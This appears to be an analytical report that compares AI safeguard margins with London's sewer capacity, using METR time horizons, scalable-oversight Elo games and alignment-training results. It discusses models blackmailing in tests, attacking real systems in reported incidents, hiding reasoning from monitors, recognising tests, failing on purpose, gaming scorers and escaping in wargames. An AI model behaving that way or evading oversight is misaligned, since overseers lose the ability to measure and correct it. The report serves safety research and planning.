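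Training on near-copies of the tests and training on advice worked about equally well on the original tests, but the model trained on advice did better in a broader audit. Training on near-copies did not reduce misbehaviour in audits that it hadn't targeted. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which received some of that training before release, had a blackmail rate near zero but still misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than Claude Opus 4.5. Training on near-copies also makes the test less useful, because a low score becomes weak evidence of how the model behaves elsewhere.

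In another experiment, training on documents about the constitution and on stories of well-behaved AIs cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although few, if any, of the stories related to blackmail. The improvement from this kind of training also lasted through later training. But these experiments used mostly small and medium-sized models, and Kutasov and colleagues acknowledge that the techniques may work less well as models become more capable.

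### How far does good behaviour carry over?

Seven months later, Jack Lindsey of Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies the internal workings of models, gave a less encouraging view in *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026). Lindsey wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is consistent with the earlier results, since Kutasov and colleagues had also found that many kinds of training carry over badly and had picked out the ones that did better. Lindsey's judgement suggests that such successes are still exceptions.

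Other results are mixed. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* describes a similar attempt to shape a model with documents about AIs behaving well or badly. The effects of the bad documents tended to disappear after later training in reasoning, and training on good documents instead of bad ones made no substantial difference in more realistic tests. The two companies used different models, documents and tests, any of which could explain the disagreement. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) found that documents describing the intended behaviour could lead two models to adopt different values even when their later alignment training was identical. A developer who looked only at that later training would not expect the difference.

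*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) provides the best evidence that repairs can keep up with growth. It reports on AI agents that devised training methods against ten known failures, such as deception and flattery. The best methods also worked on tests the agents hadn't used and on models up to 4.7 times larger, and they outperformed the methods of 28 experienced researchers who had up to eight hours each. However, a larger model isn't always more capable in the ways that matter, and all ten failures already had public tests, which the blackmail problem lacked until someone thought to look for it.

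Nobody specifies the range of situations alignment training should cover, so when a model misbehaves in a new setting, its developer often can't tell whether the setting went beyond what the training was built for or the training never worked properly. Anthropic could identify the gap in Claude 4's training only by looking back at what that training had contained.

Developers rely partly on monitoring to catch what training misses, and growth may be weakening that too. A common method is to read the reasoning a model writes out before it acts. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning less useful for monitoring than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. If this continues, more reasoning will bypass the monitor even though the monitor works as well as ever, an exceedance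 much like London's. Lindsey's team is working on methods that inspect a model's internal activity directly.

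## Can the remaining margin be measured before it runs out?

An owner who knows the load, the capacity and the load's rate of growth can calculate how long a margin will last. Suppose the load doubles every *T* months while the capacity stays at *M* times today's load. After *t* months the load has multiplied by 2 to the power *t*/*T*. The margin runs out when that multiple reaches *M*, which happens at

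*t* = *T* × log₂(*M*)

This is the car park formula with a doubling time instead of a yearly percentage. The margin is adequate only if *t* is longer than the lead time, so an owner with a lead time of *D* months needs a margin of more than 2 to the power *D*/*T*.

Because the time left grows with the logarithm of *M*, a large margin runs out sooner than its size suggests. Doubling the capacity adds one doubling time, whether *M* rises from 2 to 4 or from 50 to 100.

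### Twelve years for London

Bazalgette provided for 17¼ million cubic feet of sewage a day when the flow was 14 million, which left room for 23% growth, or about 0.3 of a doubling. The *Report upon the public health and sanitary condition* of Battersea for 1894 summarises the findings of a commission on London's water supply, which used fifty years of census returns to project that Greater London would grow by 18.2% a decade. At that rate the population would double in about 41 years. If sewage grew at the same rate, it would use up the margin in about twelve and a half years, by roughly 1877.

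The rate is only illustrative, because Greater London was much larger than the area the interceptors served and its growth had been uneven. Still, the answer is close to what happened. The 1881 census found 3.8 million people in the area Bazalgette had drained, 10% more than he had provided for. At the same rate, that excess would have taken nearly six years to build up, so the population would have passed his limit in about 1875. Counting people is a fair substitute for measuring sewage, because Londoners in 1891 used an average of 31.19 gallons of water per person per day, and Bazalgette had allowed 31¼.

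The Metropolitan Board of Works went ahead with the scheme in 1858 and finished the main works in 1875, so the lead time was about seventeen years. This followed a long delay. Bazalgette recalled that an earlier body invited designs in 1849, received 116 and resigned while trying to choose one. If an enlargement had also needed seventeen years, the Board would have had to start it in about 1860, a year after construction of the original began. An enlargement would probably have gone faster, since the Board now existed and could borrow. Exceeding the planned amount of sewage was also not an emergency, because the excess at first only took up room meant for rain.

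The census counted Londoners only once a decade, so a twelve-year margin in the sewers' capacity could run out almost ten years before the next count showed it.

### Seven months for a fourfold margin

For AI, a fourfold margin lasts two doublings, so how long it lasts depends on which estimate of the doubling time is right. These estimates usually come from the time horizon, which tracks how long a task models can complete. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) gives METR's latest estimate as roughly 3.6 months. The doubling time has been shrinking. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, August 2025) put it at about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. AISI's February 2026 estimate for hacking tasks was 4.7 months.

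| Estimate | Doubling time | Life of a fourfold margin |
|---|---|---|
| METR's tasks, long-run average as of 2025 | 210 days | 14 months |
| METR's tasks, 2024 | 185 days | 12 months |
| METR's tasks, first part of 2025 | 135 days | 9 months |
| AISI's hacking tasks, February 2026 | 4.7 months | 9 months |
| METR's tasks, November 2026 | 3.6 months | 7 months |

METR changed its tasks between the earlier estimates and the latest one, so some of the apparent acceleration may come from the new tasks. But a developer who used the long-run figure to plan a margin that would last fourteen months would get about seven at the current pace.

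Seven months is enough for some repairs. Anthropic rebuilt its checks on training environments in roughly a month, and at a doubling time of 3.6 months, a one-month lead time needs a margin of only 1.21. But its published results on two successive generations of misuse filters came a year apart. If a replacement really takes a year, the margin has to be tenfold, while London's 1.23 would last about a month.

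The owner also needs time to notice the problem. With a test every six months, the interval in Anthropic's 2024 policy, the load could more than triple between readings. The owner should add the time between readings, and the time each reading takes, to the lead time before comparing the total with *t*.

All this assumes that somebody can supply *M*. London's engineers could, by dividing one flow of water by another.

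### Monitors that record the spill

By the end of 2020, water companies in England had fitted most sewer overflows with event duration monitors, which record when a spill starts and stops. In 2021 the monitors recorded 372,533 spills lasting about 2.7 million hours in total, according to *Combined sewer overflows* (Giakoumis and Voulvoulis, 2023).

A monitor of this kind shows only that the margin has already gone. It doesn't show how much sewage escaped or why, and it can't distinguish a sewer that nearly overflowed from one that was almost empty. The companies also report their own data. Northumbrian Water raised its figure for one works in Hendon, in north-east England, from under 16 hours to 646 after a complaint.

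To find out why the overflows ran so long, Giakoumis and Voulvoulis linked each one to the treatment works it served. They then divided the most sewage the works could fully treat by its average flow in dry weather, both in cubic metres a day. This ratio is a margin in the same sense as the car park's. They took a ratio of 3 as sufficient for large works and 6 for small ones, where a shower of rain changes the flow more. Of the systems that spilled in 2021, 79% of the large ones and 82% of the small ones were below these ratios.

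Spills were longer where the ratio was lower. The researchers used the longest-running overflow in each system to represent it. Among large works, that overflow ran for an average of 972 hours in 2021 where the ratio was between 1 and 2, 784 hours between 2 and 3, 506 between 3 and 6, and 441 above 6. The exception was the group with ratios below 1, which averaged 700 hours but included only thirteen works.

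Lack of capacity at the works doesn't fully explain the problem, since even the works with the highest ratios had overflows running for the equivalent of 18 days a year. The pipes leading to a works can also be too small. The study had to infer which overflow belonged to which works, and its method was right in 84% of the cases it could check. But the companies' own explanations also support the link to capacity. They gave a reason for 1,565 overflows and blamed insufficient capacity for 79.4% of them. They blamed exceptional weather, which would have put less blame on them, for only 1.3%.

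The ratio is more useful than the monitors because it can be calculated without waiting for a spill. The two permitted flows were in the same unit and already in a public register, so anyone could have divided one by the other while a works still had room. Yet Giakoumis and Voulvoulis describe their study as the first to estimate capacity uniformly across England's systems, and by then the country had fitted thousands of monitors.

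Incident reports are AI's closest equivalent to spill monitors. Anthropic, for example, learned of the break-ins that occurred during its hacking tests only when it searched old transcripts. Such records help with repairs but give no warning of the first failure.

### How to measure a time horizon

A time horizon can give an earlier signal because a model's success rate falls gradually as tasks get longer. Testers can therefore see a model improving on tasks of a given difficulty long before it completes them reliably.

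METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. METR collects tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity that a computer can score automatically. It pays skilled professionals, with about five years' experience on average, to do most of them, and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs the model six times on each task and fits a curve that predicts the chance of success from the human time. In its simplest form the curve is

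*p* = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*b*)

where *t* is the human time for the task, *b* sets how steeply success falls and *h* is the 50% time horizon. When *t* equals *h*, the fraction is one half. The model itself usually works several times faster than the human, so a 40-hour horizon doesn't mean that it runs for 40 hours.

The whole process takes at least one to two weeks. At a doubling time of 3.6 months, the frontier horizon grows by up to about 9% in that time, which is tolerable. Coverage is a bigger problem, because METR has limited staff and doesn't test every important model. In mid-2026, its list of recent models without a horizon included Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5.

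According to Faisal, by November models including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could finish tasks that take a person about a working week. That exceeds the January forecast in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026), which was about 24 hours by the end of the year.

### Too few long tasks

The measurements became less precise as the horizons grew. Cotra, who works at METR, reported in March that Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The top of that range is more than twelve times the bottom, a difference of about 3.6 doublings, or thirteen months of growth at the current pace. The uncertainty about one model's horizon was therefore larger than a fourfold margin.

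The main cause was a shortage of long tasks. To locate the point where a model starts to fail, a tester needs enough tasks on both sides of it, and in January METR (2026) admitted that its enlarged set still had relatively few that the newest models couldn't do. For many of the long tasks, METR had also guessed how long a human would take instead of measuring it. By May, METR was warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

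Small choices in the analysis matter more when there are so few failures to fit. In March, METR (2026) corrected a mistake in its statistical model, and the correction cut the time horizons of recent AI models by up to 20% but changed those of older models less.

In November, METR released a new set of much longer and more open-ended tasks. The report on them, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), states the remaining difficulty in its title. Models did much worse on the new tasks that call for judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes one in which models designed new AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff considered useful. In another, models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

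Epoch AI found a similar gap when it gave six models real tasks from its own office. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, though two of them top its index of general capability.

A single horizon therefore can't measure the load on every safeguard. A sandbox has to withstand the model's hacking skill, which a computer can score and which is improving quickly. A safeguard that relies on catching bad research advice has to withstand a different skill, which the headline horizon may overstate.

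### The speed is clearer than the distance

Independent checks suggest that the doubling time is more reliable than any single horizon. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, recalculated the figures while allowing for errors in the human task times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but the horizons could shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if the human times were consistently wrong by as much as one person's time typically differs from another's. Counting the people who attempted a task and failed would raise the horizons by 28% to 47%.

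A factor of 2.3 is 1.2 doublings, or a little over four months. So a developer using the margin formula may know *T* quite well but *M* badly. *T* could also be biased if METR gave its harder tasks to stronger professionals, because their times would make those tasks look shorter than they are. The analysis couldn't test for this without more data.

Human time is also an uneven scale for measuring how difficult tasks are for models. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, examined 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty for a model rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Difficulty hardly rose between tasks that take people about 2 minutes and those that take about 30. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

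A margin written as a multiple, such as fourfold, could disappear with one modest improvement if it spans the flat stretch. Outside that stretch, Fithian found that difficulty rose almost as steadily as METR assumes, and today's best models are far above 30 minutes. Nobody yet has enough multi-week tasks to know whether another flat stretch lies ahead.

### Rating the overseer against the overseen

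Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, measured a safeguard and the model it has to contain on one scale. They studied scalable oversight, in which a weaker AI that people trust supervises a stronger one that they don't. Their scale is Elo, the rating system used in chess. An overseer rated *G* beats an opponent rated *H* with probability

*p* = 1 / (1 + 10^((*H* − *G*)/400))

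Equal ratings give even odds, and a player 400 points behind wins about one game in eleven.

The researchers gave each model separate ratings as an overseer and as an opponent in four games:

- **Mafia:** five villagers try to identify one hidden enemy through discussion and votes.
- **Debate:** two models argue opposite answers over three rounds, and a weaker judge picks one.
- **Backdoor Code:** one model hides a malicious function in a program, and another inspects the code for it.
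- **Wargames:** a fictional company's AI tries to escape over five simulated months while a monitor tries to stop it, and a third model narrates the result.

They then compared these ratings with the models' general ability, measured by scores from Chatbot Arena, a public site where people vote for the better of two answers. In Debate and Wargames, more capable models were better overseers but hardly better opponents. In Mafia, both roles improved, but the overseer improved faster. Backdoor Code was the worrying case, because general ability helped the attacker more than the inspector. The stronger attackers were more likely to write backdoors that worked, but they were no better at hiding them.

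Using these trends, Engels and colleagues estimated how often oversight would succeed when the strongest model was 400 points of general ability above the first overseer. They allowed several steps, in which a trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then checks the next. More steps make each gap smaller, but every step has to succeed. Three steps that each work 90% of the time succeed together only 73% of the time. With the best number of steps for each game, the results were:

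| Game | Estimated success at a 400-point gap |
|---|---|
| Debate | 51.7% |
| Mafia | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | 10.0% |
| Wargames | 9.4% |

Oversight added almost nothing even in Debate, which looks like the exception because a judge who tossed a coin would be right half the time. Success generally fell as the gap widened.

The same paper converts a failure rate into a time. If oversight fails with probability *p* on each occasion, and occasions come every τ months, the chance of no failure in *t* months is (1 − *p*) to the power *t*/τ. With a 10% failure rate and two occasions a year, that chance falls to half after about 3.3 years. This is the flood formula from the start of the report, and it shows that a safeguard can fail before its margin is gone.

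The percentages deserve little weight today because the games were simple, the models were from early 2025 or before, and they misbehaved because the researchers told them to. An AI that role-plays an escape may not be able to carry one out. The judge in Debate also heard from two models that opposed each other, while advanced models might cooperate to deceive it. The method is more useful than the percentages because it shows how fast a particular kind of oversight weakens as the gap grows, and a developer could repeat it with current models and a real monitoring system.

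### When a model can do more than the test shows

Underestimating the load by a factor of *k* makes the margin seem to last *T* × log₂(*k*) longer than it will, where *T* is the load's doubling time. With a doubling time of 3.6 months, if a model's true horizon is twice the measured one, the developer has 3.6 months less than expected.

Tests can underestimate a model if the tester fails to draw out what it can do. METR first tries each model on a small, separate set of tasks to choose the software that gives the model its tools and to fix spurious failures. After the main runs, it checks whether the model had enough tokens to finish. These steps reduce the error, but they can't rule out that a more skilled tester would have done better. AISI's results on its simulated company network were still improving when the attempts reached their token limit.

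Testers can also overestimate what a model can do. A model may cheat the scoring and appear to complete a task it can't do, so METR searches its test runs for cheating and has several people review the suspicious ones. Overestimating is usually the safer mistake, but it can use up money and patience that people will need later to deal with real dangers.

### When a model recognises the test

A model may also behave differently because it recognises a test. It could fail on purpose to hide an ability, which would make the load look smaller. Or it could behave well only while it thinks somebody is watching, which would make its safety training look stronger.

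Tests can greatly overstate a model's safety if the model recognises them. Suppose a model misbehaves in 10% of real situations of a certain kind, but recognises 80% of the tests and behaves perfectly in those. The tester will see misbehaviour in only 2% of tests and will think the model five times safer than it is. These figures are invented, and real ones are hard to get because a model may recognise a test without saying so.

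In Anthropic's July incidents, the models made the opposite mistake and attacked real systems that their instructions had described as simulated. Mythos 5 still attacked when researchers made the systems look more real, so its belief about whether it was being tested apparently made little difference, but that result comes from one edited transcript. A better check would compare a model's behaviour in tests with its behaviour in ordinary use, where it has less reason to think it is being tested.

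### When an average hides the failures

An average score can also overstate how reliable a model is. On a test of 100 easy questions, a model might always get the same 80 right and get each of the other 20 right 85% of the time. It would average 97% on a single try. If the tester asked every question ten times and counted only those the model got right every time, the score would fall to about 84%.

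When testers measure a dangerous ability, the score that matters is the best the model can do, because an attacker can try again until the model succeeds. Attackers can also retry against a safeguard, so the score that matters there is the one that counts every lapse. A filter as uneven as this imaginary model would look 97% reliable in a single round of tests, but an attacker who tried each request ten times would get about one request in six past it.

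Time horizons also hide how much reliability varies between tasks of similar length. GPT-5's horizon, the task length at which it succeeds about half the time, was about 2 hours and 17 minutes. METR found that on tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. A safeguard designed for a model that succeeds half the time on every such task would therefore face one that always succeeds on some of them.

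METR doesn't report a 99% horizon, because that would need many more tasks and a single broken one could distort the result. The curve suggests how far it might fall below the 50% and 80% horizons. If *b* is 1, a model with a 50% horizon of 40 hours would have an 80% horizon of 10 hours and a 99% horizon of about 24 minutes. The true slope varies from model to model, so these numbers only illustrate the size of the difference.

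London's water companies supplied an average of 31.19 gallons a head in 1891, which nearly matched Bazalgette's allowance, but individual companies' averages ranged from about 27 to about 48. A sewer in the district that used the most water could have been short of capacity even though the citywide average was in line with the plan.

### Hours that can't be divided by hours

Better tests would reduce all these errors, but they would not remove the main obstacle, which is that developers seldom measure load and capacity in the same unit.

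| System | Load | Capacity |
|---|---|---|
| London's sewers | Cubic feet of sewage a day | Cubic feet of sewage a day |
| English treatment works | Cubic metres a day in dry weather | Cubic metres a day fully treated |
| Anthropic's environment checks | New environments in a given period | Environments vetted in the same period |
| Oversight games | Opponent's Elo rating | Overseer's Elo rating |
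| Misuse filters | Human hours of work the model can do | Expert hours needed to find a universal jailbreak |
| Alignment training | Situations the model will meet | Misbehaviour rate in chosen tests |

In the first four rows, dividing one column by the other gives a margin, or subtracting in the case of Elo ratings. Division doesn't give a margin for the misuse filters, even though both columns are in hours, because one is the effort of a person attacking a filter and the other is the difficulty of the work a model can do. AISI's experts needed more than seven hours to find a universal jailbreak in one model, and the best models now have horizons of about forty hours, but the ratio of those figures doesn't show a developer how much margin is left.

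A developer could get a usable measure of a safeguard's capacity by attacking it with increasingly capable models and recording the strongest one it reliably withstands. Capacity and load would then be in the same unit. Some doubts about human times would also be less serious, because an error that inflated both horizons equally would cancel out of the ratio.

The developer has no attacker stronger than its best model, so the test can show that a safeguard holds today, but not that it would hold against an attacker four times as capable. Bazalgette could calculate what a pipe would carry before any water ran through it, but there is no equivalent formula for a filter or a monitor. The nearest substitute is to test older, weaker monitors against today's best model, see how quickly their success falls as the capability gap widens, and project that trend to the current monitor and a future model.

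## Where does the comparison between rain and AI capability fail?

The comparison fails for a model that works against its own safeguards and for irreversible harm. It also can't supply one design basis for a whole general-purpose model, although a single safeguard can have one. The other differences limit the comparison but don't invalidate it, mostly because engineers in other industries have faced similar problems.

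A design basis needs a load that somebody can state in advance and a way to show that the system withstands it. The comparison fails if some difference between rain and AI capability removes either of these, but it is only limited if the difference makes the load figure harder to choose or check.

### New capabilities have no rainfall record

Engineers estimate a storm's return period from long rainfall records, but a new AI capability has no such record. An observer needs about 300 years without an event to show, with 95% confidence, that it happens less than once a century, just as a tester needs nearly 300 failed attempts to rule out a 1% success rate. By the same calculation, a model that has run for three months without a serious incident could still have a true rate of twelve a year.

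Because AI models are heavily used, a developer can collect millions of transcripts in the time a weather station records a few storms. These give good estimates of how often common failures occur. But a new model may behave differently, so each release makes much of the record less useful.

But many design bases never depended on frequencies. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos et al., 2025) compares five industries. Nuclear engineers choose severe but credible accidents, such as the loss of a reactor's coolant, and assume that the worst single failure of a safety system happens at the same time. They then check whether the reactor stays within fixed limits, without using probabilities in the calculation. Aircraft makers must show that a plane can still climb after losing an engine at the worst moment of take-off, however rare that is. The US Navy's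 submarine safety programme doesn't accept probability estimates as evidence for certification because nobody can verify them.

When engineers need a probability but have no record, they ask experts. Touzet and colleagues describe a 2025 study by Murray in which cybersecurity specialists looked at increasingly difficult tasks that a model could solve. The specialists estimated how likely attackers with such a model would be to complete one step of an attack. Such estimates are hard to check, but Bazalgette himself had only several years of rainfall measurements. Without a record, nobody can specify a "1-in-100-year capability", but a developer can still state a level of ability that a safeguard must withstand.

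### Attackers look for the weak pipe

Suppose a defence covers 99 of the 100 ways into a system. A threat that arrived at random would get through 1% of the time, but an attacker who can try all 100 will always get in. Collman, Rogero and Brewer make the same point about AI safeguards in *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, an essay published through the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) that expresses only their own views.

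Sewers that run side by side share the flow, so enlarging any of them helps. But an attacker who can choose between several routes can use the weakest one, so the system is only as strong as that route, and strengthening the others doesn't make it safer.

Security engineers already use a version of the design basis called a design basis threat, which specifies the attackers that a system must withstand. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest using one for AI. A developer might specify a novice with a month to spare, or a criminal gang using the best model available for download. Unlike rain, attackers adapt to new defences and soon make old data obsolete, so the comparison is limited where human attackers are involved. The developer would need to revise the specification often and track the attackers' growing skill as a load.

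The comparison fails if a model works against its developers. A rain gauge may under-record a cloudburst by accident, but such a model could fail tests on purpose, then exploit whatever gap its safeguards leave. Collman and colleagues argue that in mature industries, the thing being assessed can't subvert the assessment. Touzet and colleagues point out that models can already find ways around rules, for instance by following the wording of an instruction while defeating its purpose, so even a well-defined limit may not hold.

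The best reply is to use safeguards that don't rely on the model's cooperation. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend guards, relatively simple external devices that check a few measurements and step in when a system leaves its safe region. Operators can protect a reactor by watching temperature, pressure and flow without following everything in its core. But nobody has defined the safe region for a model that writes software, sends messages and does thousands of other kinds of work. Until someone does, the comparison fails wherever safety depends on measuring an uncooperative model. It is unclear how often that happens today. In Anthropic's July incidents, for example, the models attacked real systems but didn't hide what they had done.

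### One gauge is not enough

Bazalgette could express his allowance for rain as a single depth of water per day, but AI capability is much less even. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared time horizons estimated from general capability scores with OpenAI's and Google's data on real work inside the companies. At an 80% success rate, the estimated horizon was 33 times as long as in OpenAI's data and 41 times as long as in Google's.

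Training partly explains why AI does better at some tasks than others. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results, has worked best in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answer. Newsroom America explains that it is harder to use where success is vague or slow to confirm, such as in choosing a new research direction. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) describe a "growing chasm" between the two kinds of task. In their first open-ended tests, expert reviewers firmly rejected the research papers that AI agents wrote.

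Like AI capability, rain isn't quite a single quantity. In the London floods of 2021, the storm's track and the tide affected the result more than any other factor the experts varied. Engineers deal with several loads by setting a design basis for each. A nuclear plant can have separate design bases for an earthquake, a flood and an object crashing into the reactor building. An AI developer could do the same for hacking and for help with biological weapons.

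A list of events to design for is much harder to complete for AI than for rain. Bloomfield and Rushby doubt that anyone could easily find a set of events that covers AI's uses well enough. Touzet and colleagues call a fixed list of design basis accidents "unworkable" for advanced AI, because developers release general-purpose models into many settings and may not foresee what the models can do. Collman and colleagues write that abilities tend to improve together, so a model that crosses a listed threshold may also have crossed an unlisted one. In the commitments that Collman and colleagues reviewed, Anthropic left out persuasion because the company didn't yet understand the risk well enough.

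A general-purpose model cannot have a single design basis. A filter against requests for biological weapons has a much narrower job, so its developer can state what it must withstand.

### Developers choose how much capability to build

AI developers decide how large a model to train and when to release it, while sewer engineers can't control the rain. A developer whose safeguards are late can therefore stop making its models more capable. In September 2026, for example, Parekh reported in the newsletter post *AI* that OpenAI had paused training for the second time since July.

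The contrast is weaker than it looks, because people's choices caused London to outgrow its allowance for sewage. Parliament required houses to drain into the sewers, officials connected new districts, and owners later paved their gardens, but nobody chose the total flow. Similarly, an AI company controls its own models but not its rivals' models or the ones that attackers download.

A pause also takes preparation. Anthropic's first framework committed the company to managing its plans and finances so that it could afford one. Collman and colleagues found that Anthropic had dropped this commitment by March 2025, although it still promised to pause if it couldn't meet the required standard. Unlike rain, AI capability depends on developers' choices, which is an advantage for AI safety provided developers are willing to hold back.

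### Some failures can't serve as lessons

Before the recent repairs, London's sewers overflowed about 60 times a year. Each spill did limited damage and gave engineers something to measure. AI systems also have frequent small failures that developers learn from, but some possible failures are much larger. Collman and colleagues observe that a failed bridge can't kill a billion people, while leading AI developers themselves discuss human extinction. Even a smaller failure can be permanent. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of losing secret information. Similarly, a thief who copies a model can keep it indefinitely.

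Nuclear meltdowns are also too rare for engineers to estimate their frequency from experience alone. In 1975 the American Reactor Safety Study estimated the risk of rare accidents by breaking them into more common events. It used event trees, which trace what could happen after something goes wrong, and fault trees, which work backwards from a failure to the combinations of faults that could cause it. If a pump fails to start once in 100 attempts, and its backup independently does the same, both will fail about once in 10,000. Engineers can estimate that figure without waiting for both pumps to fail.

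The method depends on parts that engineers can test separately, and a neural network has no such parts. It also spread widely only after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, where equipment failures and human errors combined in a way that the older analysis had struggled to predict. The oil industry investigates near misses partly to turn unknown risks into documented ones, and AI developers could do more of this. But a near miss gives useful warning of a disaster only if the two share a cause.

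London built its sewers, saw them overflow and spent twenty-four years on a repair. Repairing a system after it fails is useless if nobody can reverse the failure, so the comparison with sewers does not hold in such cases. A nuclear plant is a better model because its designers try to prevent even the first severe accident, though their methods are difficult to apply to AI.

### One flaw reaches every user at once

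Suppose 1,000 organisations each run different software, and each program has an independent 1% chance of failing on a given day. About ten will fail on a typical day, and practically never all 1,000 together. If they all depend on one model with the same 1% chance of failure, none will fail on most days, but all will fail together about once in a hundred days. The average is still ten failures a day. Adding a second model as a backup helps less than it seems. Bloomfield and Rushby warn that engineers can't assume two systems fail independently, even if separate teams built them. They also warn that minor risks may become intolerable when AI repeats them on a vast scale.

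Aviation has long faced the same problem, because airlines around the world fly the same types of aircraft. The fatal crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX followed from a hazard common to the type, in which a single faulty sensor could wrongly activate the flight-control software. Regulators approve the design as a whole and can ground every aircraft of that type.

Copying also makes repairs faster. A company that runs a model on its own servers can replace it for all its customers at once, though it can't recall a model that people have downloaded. London's sewers could also fail together, since a high tide could shut many outlets at once. Copying limits the comparison because it makes more failures happen together, but people can still state the load a safeguard should handle and test it.

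### Does capability grow steadily or in jumps?

Researchers have argued about sudden gains since 2022, when Wei and colleagues reported that some abilities were absent in smaller models but appeared abruptly above a certain size. *Scaling Trends for Multi-Hop Contextual Reasoning in Mid-Scale Language Models* (2026) recounts that Ganguli and colleagues warned that same year that dangerous abilities might appear the same way. In 2023 Schaeffer and colleagues replied that the jumps might be an illusion caused by the choice of score. They found that some jumps disappeared under a smoother measure, according to the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026).

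A task with ten steps illustrates their argument. If a scorer gives credit only when all ten are right, steady improvement on each step looks like a sudden gain:

| Chance of getting each step right | Chance of getting all ten right |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 70% | 3% |
| 80% | 11% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 95% | 60% |

This reassures a developer only if someone is measuring the individual steps. A ten-step attack that fails at the ninth step does much less harm than one that succeeds, so the all-or-nothing score may be the one that matters for a safeguard.

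Some jumps in AI capability are also real. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studied small language models of five sizes, with ten training runs per size, each starting from different random settings. In one task, the model had to continue a repeated sequence. The probability it gave to the correct answer stayed very low, then shot up between one saved version of the model and the next. Because this probability is a smooth measure, a harsh scoring rule can't explain the jump. The timing varied from run to run. Larger models learned the task earlier on average, and some of the smaller ones never learned it.

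The jump coincided with the model learning which earlier parts of the text to use when predicting the next piece. When the researchers copied this pattern into the version saved just before the jump, they recovered most of the improvement. Their largest model had only 410 million adjustable numbers, far fewer than a frontier model, and they mostly tested single examples. Still, the results suggest that both sides could be right, because individual skills may arrive abruptly and at unpredictable times while an average over many skills rises smoothly. METR's time horizon summarises many tasks in this way, so a developer who watches only the horizon could miss a new skill that defeats a safeguard.

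Even a summary measure of AI capability can be hard to interpret. Cotra reports that the longest measured time horizon rose from about 5 hours to about 12 in the two and a half months between two Claude models, but the second figure was so uncertain that the true change could have been large or close to zero.

Growth can also speed up without a jump, because AI now helps to build AI. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) cites METR's estimate, from *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as its historical rate. METR would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that METR also saw no bottleneck that would stop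 the pace from rising further. If the pace has doubled, every safety margin lasts half as long as it would have at the old pace.

Outsiders can't easily check that estimate, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to avoid helping other developers. Naam's figures are evidence against the estimate, because OpenAI's horizon on internal work grew much more slowly between June and October than the popular forecasts implied.

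The comparison is weaker for sudden jumps in AI capability. Sewers face sudden loads too, and Bazalgette expected cloudbursts, but a storm ends within hours and the sewer regains its spare capacity. A jump in capability could use up a safeguard's whole margin between two tests and, because new abilities usually remain, leave no quiet period for repairs. Collman and colleagues object that OpenAI's original plan to test at every doubling of effective compute assumed that no smaller increase would produce a dangerous ability.

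### Does safety engineering transfer?

Critics from several fields agree that AI developers should learn from older industries. They disagree about whether developers have done so, and whether anyone could meet those industries' standards with current methods.

All five industries that Touzet and colleagues studied combine fixed requirements with estimates of how likely accidents are, and the researchers want AI developers to do the same. A developer would estimate real harm, such as deaths or economic damage, and a regulator would compare the estimate with a limit set beforehand. A capability score is only one input to the estimate, because it leaves out who might attack and what they would target. For the gravest risks, Touzet and colleagues want proof that the event can't happen. Fixed requirements for these risks would come last, because nobody can provide such proof for today's models.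 To make it possible, the researchers call for work on AI systems whose safety people can verify.

In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) argue that developers could apply more of the engineering now. They object that AI safety cases tend to rely on testers having found nothing wrong with a finished model. An aircraft is safe because of decisions its makers took throughout development, and a test flight without a crash is only part of the evidence. Feakins and colleagues would start the safety case before training, when developers can still reject a design that obscures the model's reasoning, and maintain it until the model is withdrawn. Starting early wouldn't reveal what the finished model can do, but it would force developers to write down what they expect.

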